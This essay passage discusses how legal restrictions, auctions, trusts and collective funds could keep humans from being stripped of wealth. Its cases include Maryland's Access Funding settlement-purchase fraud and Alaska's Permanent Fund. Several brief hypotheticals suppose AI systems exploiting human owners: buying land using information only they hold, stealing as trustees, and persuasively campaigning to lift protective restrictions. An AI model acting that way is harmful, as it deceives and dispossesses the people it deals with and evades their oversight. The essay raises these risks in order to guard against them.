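Maryland's rules looked strict. A judge had to find that the sale was necessary, reasonable or appropriate, and that it was unlikely to cause undue hardship. The seller also needed advice from a professional they had hired themselves who had no ties to the buyer. Federal law adds a 40% tax on sales that no court has found to be in the seller's best interest.

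Nevertheless, the company Access Funding bought payments from at least a hundred injured people in the state between 2013 and 2015. In a complaint against the company, the Maryland Attorney General said the payments had a present value of about $24.5 million and the sellers received no more than $7.5 million in cash, or 31 cents on the dollar. At least 70% of the sellers had suffered lead poisoning from old paint, which can cause lasting cognitive harm, and most were between 18 and 26. Many had received advances under agreements that supposedly obliged them to help get the court's approval.

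The company named the same lawyer, Charles Smith, as the independent adviser in 155 of 158 approved sales. The Maryland Attorney General's *Former Access Funding Chief Operating Officer and Two Lawyers Convicted of Theft* (2022) reports that Smith was the best friend of an Access Funding executive and secretly received kickbacks when sales went through. A court convicted both men and the company's lawyer of a theft scheme involving 94 victims, some of whom received as little as 8 cents on the dollar. The defendants also caused the judges to receive false statements.

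The judges could have spotted the problem without superhuman intelligence by comparing the price with the present value of the payments, or by asking why one lawyer was advising everybody. Maryland has amended its law several times since 2000, generally to increase scrutiny, according to the Maryland State Bar Association. Redress for the victims has been slow. The CFPB sued in 2016 and sent out the first notices about compensation in November 2024, according to its page on *CFPB v. Access Funding, LLC*.

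An open auction might have protected the sellers more reliably than a judge. Investors often paid Access Funding two or three times what it gave the injured person, as part of the same transaction. If they did so in every deal, they paid $15 million to $22.5 million for payments that the injured people had sold for $7.5 million. An auction could have given the sellers most of the difference.

Fennell's *Adjusting Alienability* (2009) suggests requiring *second-price auctions* for some kinds of property, though to address a different problem. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three investors bid $60,000, $55,000 and $40,000 for someone's payments, the seller receives $55,000 without having to know what the payments are worth. Auctions work well for payments from a large insurer, which many investors can value. They would help less if the bidders colluded, or if the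 property were a farm and only one AI knew about the lithium.

Fennell also notes that restrictions on resale can discourage people from acquiring things just to resell them. Access Funding would have had little reason to buy the payments if it had been required to keep them for ten years. A law could also ban private sales but give owners the right to sell to the government at a set price, so that an owner who has to move still has a buyer. If that price excluded the value of the lithium, the public would gain that value instead of an AI buyer.

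Porat and Sugarman's *Limited Inalienability Rules* proposes letting people sell certain things while keeping a right to cancel the sale, which they can't give up. If this applied to land, buyers would offer less, as they would with any long right to cancel.

### How wealth can still escape

A spendthrift trust stops the beneficiary from selling future payments, but the trustee can still buy and sell the assets. The trustee could therefore steal from the trust or, even if loyal, lose money to better-informed counterparties. Trustees owe duties of loyalty and care, but enforcing those duties against an AI trustee would be as difficult as checking any other manager whose decisions the owner can't understand. A trust that had to hold a broad index fund would give the trustee fewer chances to steal or make bad trades.

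The income is also unprotected once the beneficiary receives it, and sellers can still overcharge the beneficiary. Monthly payments would reduce what anyone could take at once. The trustee could also pay for the beneficiary's rent and care directly, but the beneficiary would lose some independence.

The most serious danger is that somebody removes the restriction altogether. Officials described fee patents, which lifted the restriction, as a kind of liberation. Francis Leupp, the commissioner of Indian Affairs in 1906, spoke of freeing people from "the shackles of wardship". An AI that wanted to buy human property could make the same argument far more persuasively, and much of it would be true, since restrictions do limit freedom and lower the value of land.

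Legislators could make the restriction harder to remove by requiring two public votes a year apart. A delay could help because, in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of talking to an AI had disappeared five to ten months later. But the persuaders could start a new campaign before the second vote. A restriction that was almost impossible to remove would also be dangerous, because humans might find they had locked their wealth into the wrong thing.

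### Individual trusts or one fund for everyone

Individual trusts protect only people who have something to put in them. A collective fund could instead hold assets for all humans and pay each of them an equal income. Nobody would own a share that they could sell or divide among heirs, and every child would gain a right to payments at birth. But someone would have to supply the assets, and a government that taxed wealthy humans to do so would be taking property from some owners to protect others.

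Alaska has a fund of this kind on a small scale. Under a 1976 amendment to its constitution, the state puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a fund whose principal the legislature can't spend. Since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend that depends on living in Alaska, not on owning a share. The income has less protection than the principal. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

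Collective ownership can also keep land productive. Dippel and colleagues found that, since 1974, development on tribally owned land and on land with full title had pulled ahead of development on individual trust plots at the same rate. A tribe can decide how to use its land without asking dozens of heirs. They conclude that either full title or a return to tribal ownership would be better than leaving plots in individual trusts, and that each tribe should choose for itself.

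A large fund could also afford much better oversight than a small estate can. With a million members, it could spend $10 million a year on auditors and rival advisers at $10 per member.

However, a single fund puts everyone's wealth at risk at the same time. Suppose any manager has a 1% chance each year of losing all the money it manages. Over fifty years, about 39% of people with separate trusts would be ruined if the failures were independent, whereas a single fund would have about a 39% chance of ruining everyone. Dividing the money among ten funds would make total ruin much less likely, provided their managers did not all rely on the same AI model.

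The fund would also be an obvious political target. The 60 million acres of surplus land had belonged to tribes, not to individuals who might sell it cheaply, and Congress opened it to outsiders by statute. Collective ownership can prevent people from losing wealth through individual bad bargains, but it also allows a single law to take everything. Humans would therefore need to keep enough political power to defend the fund, which the tribes did not have.
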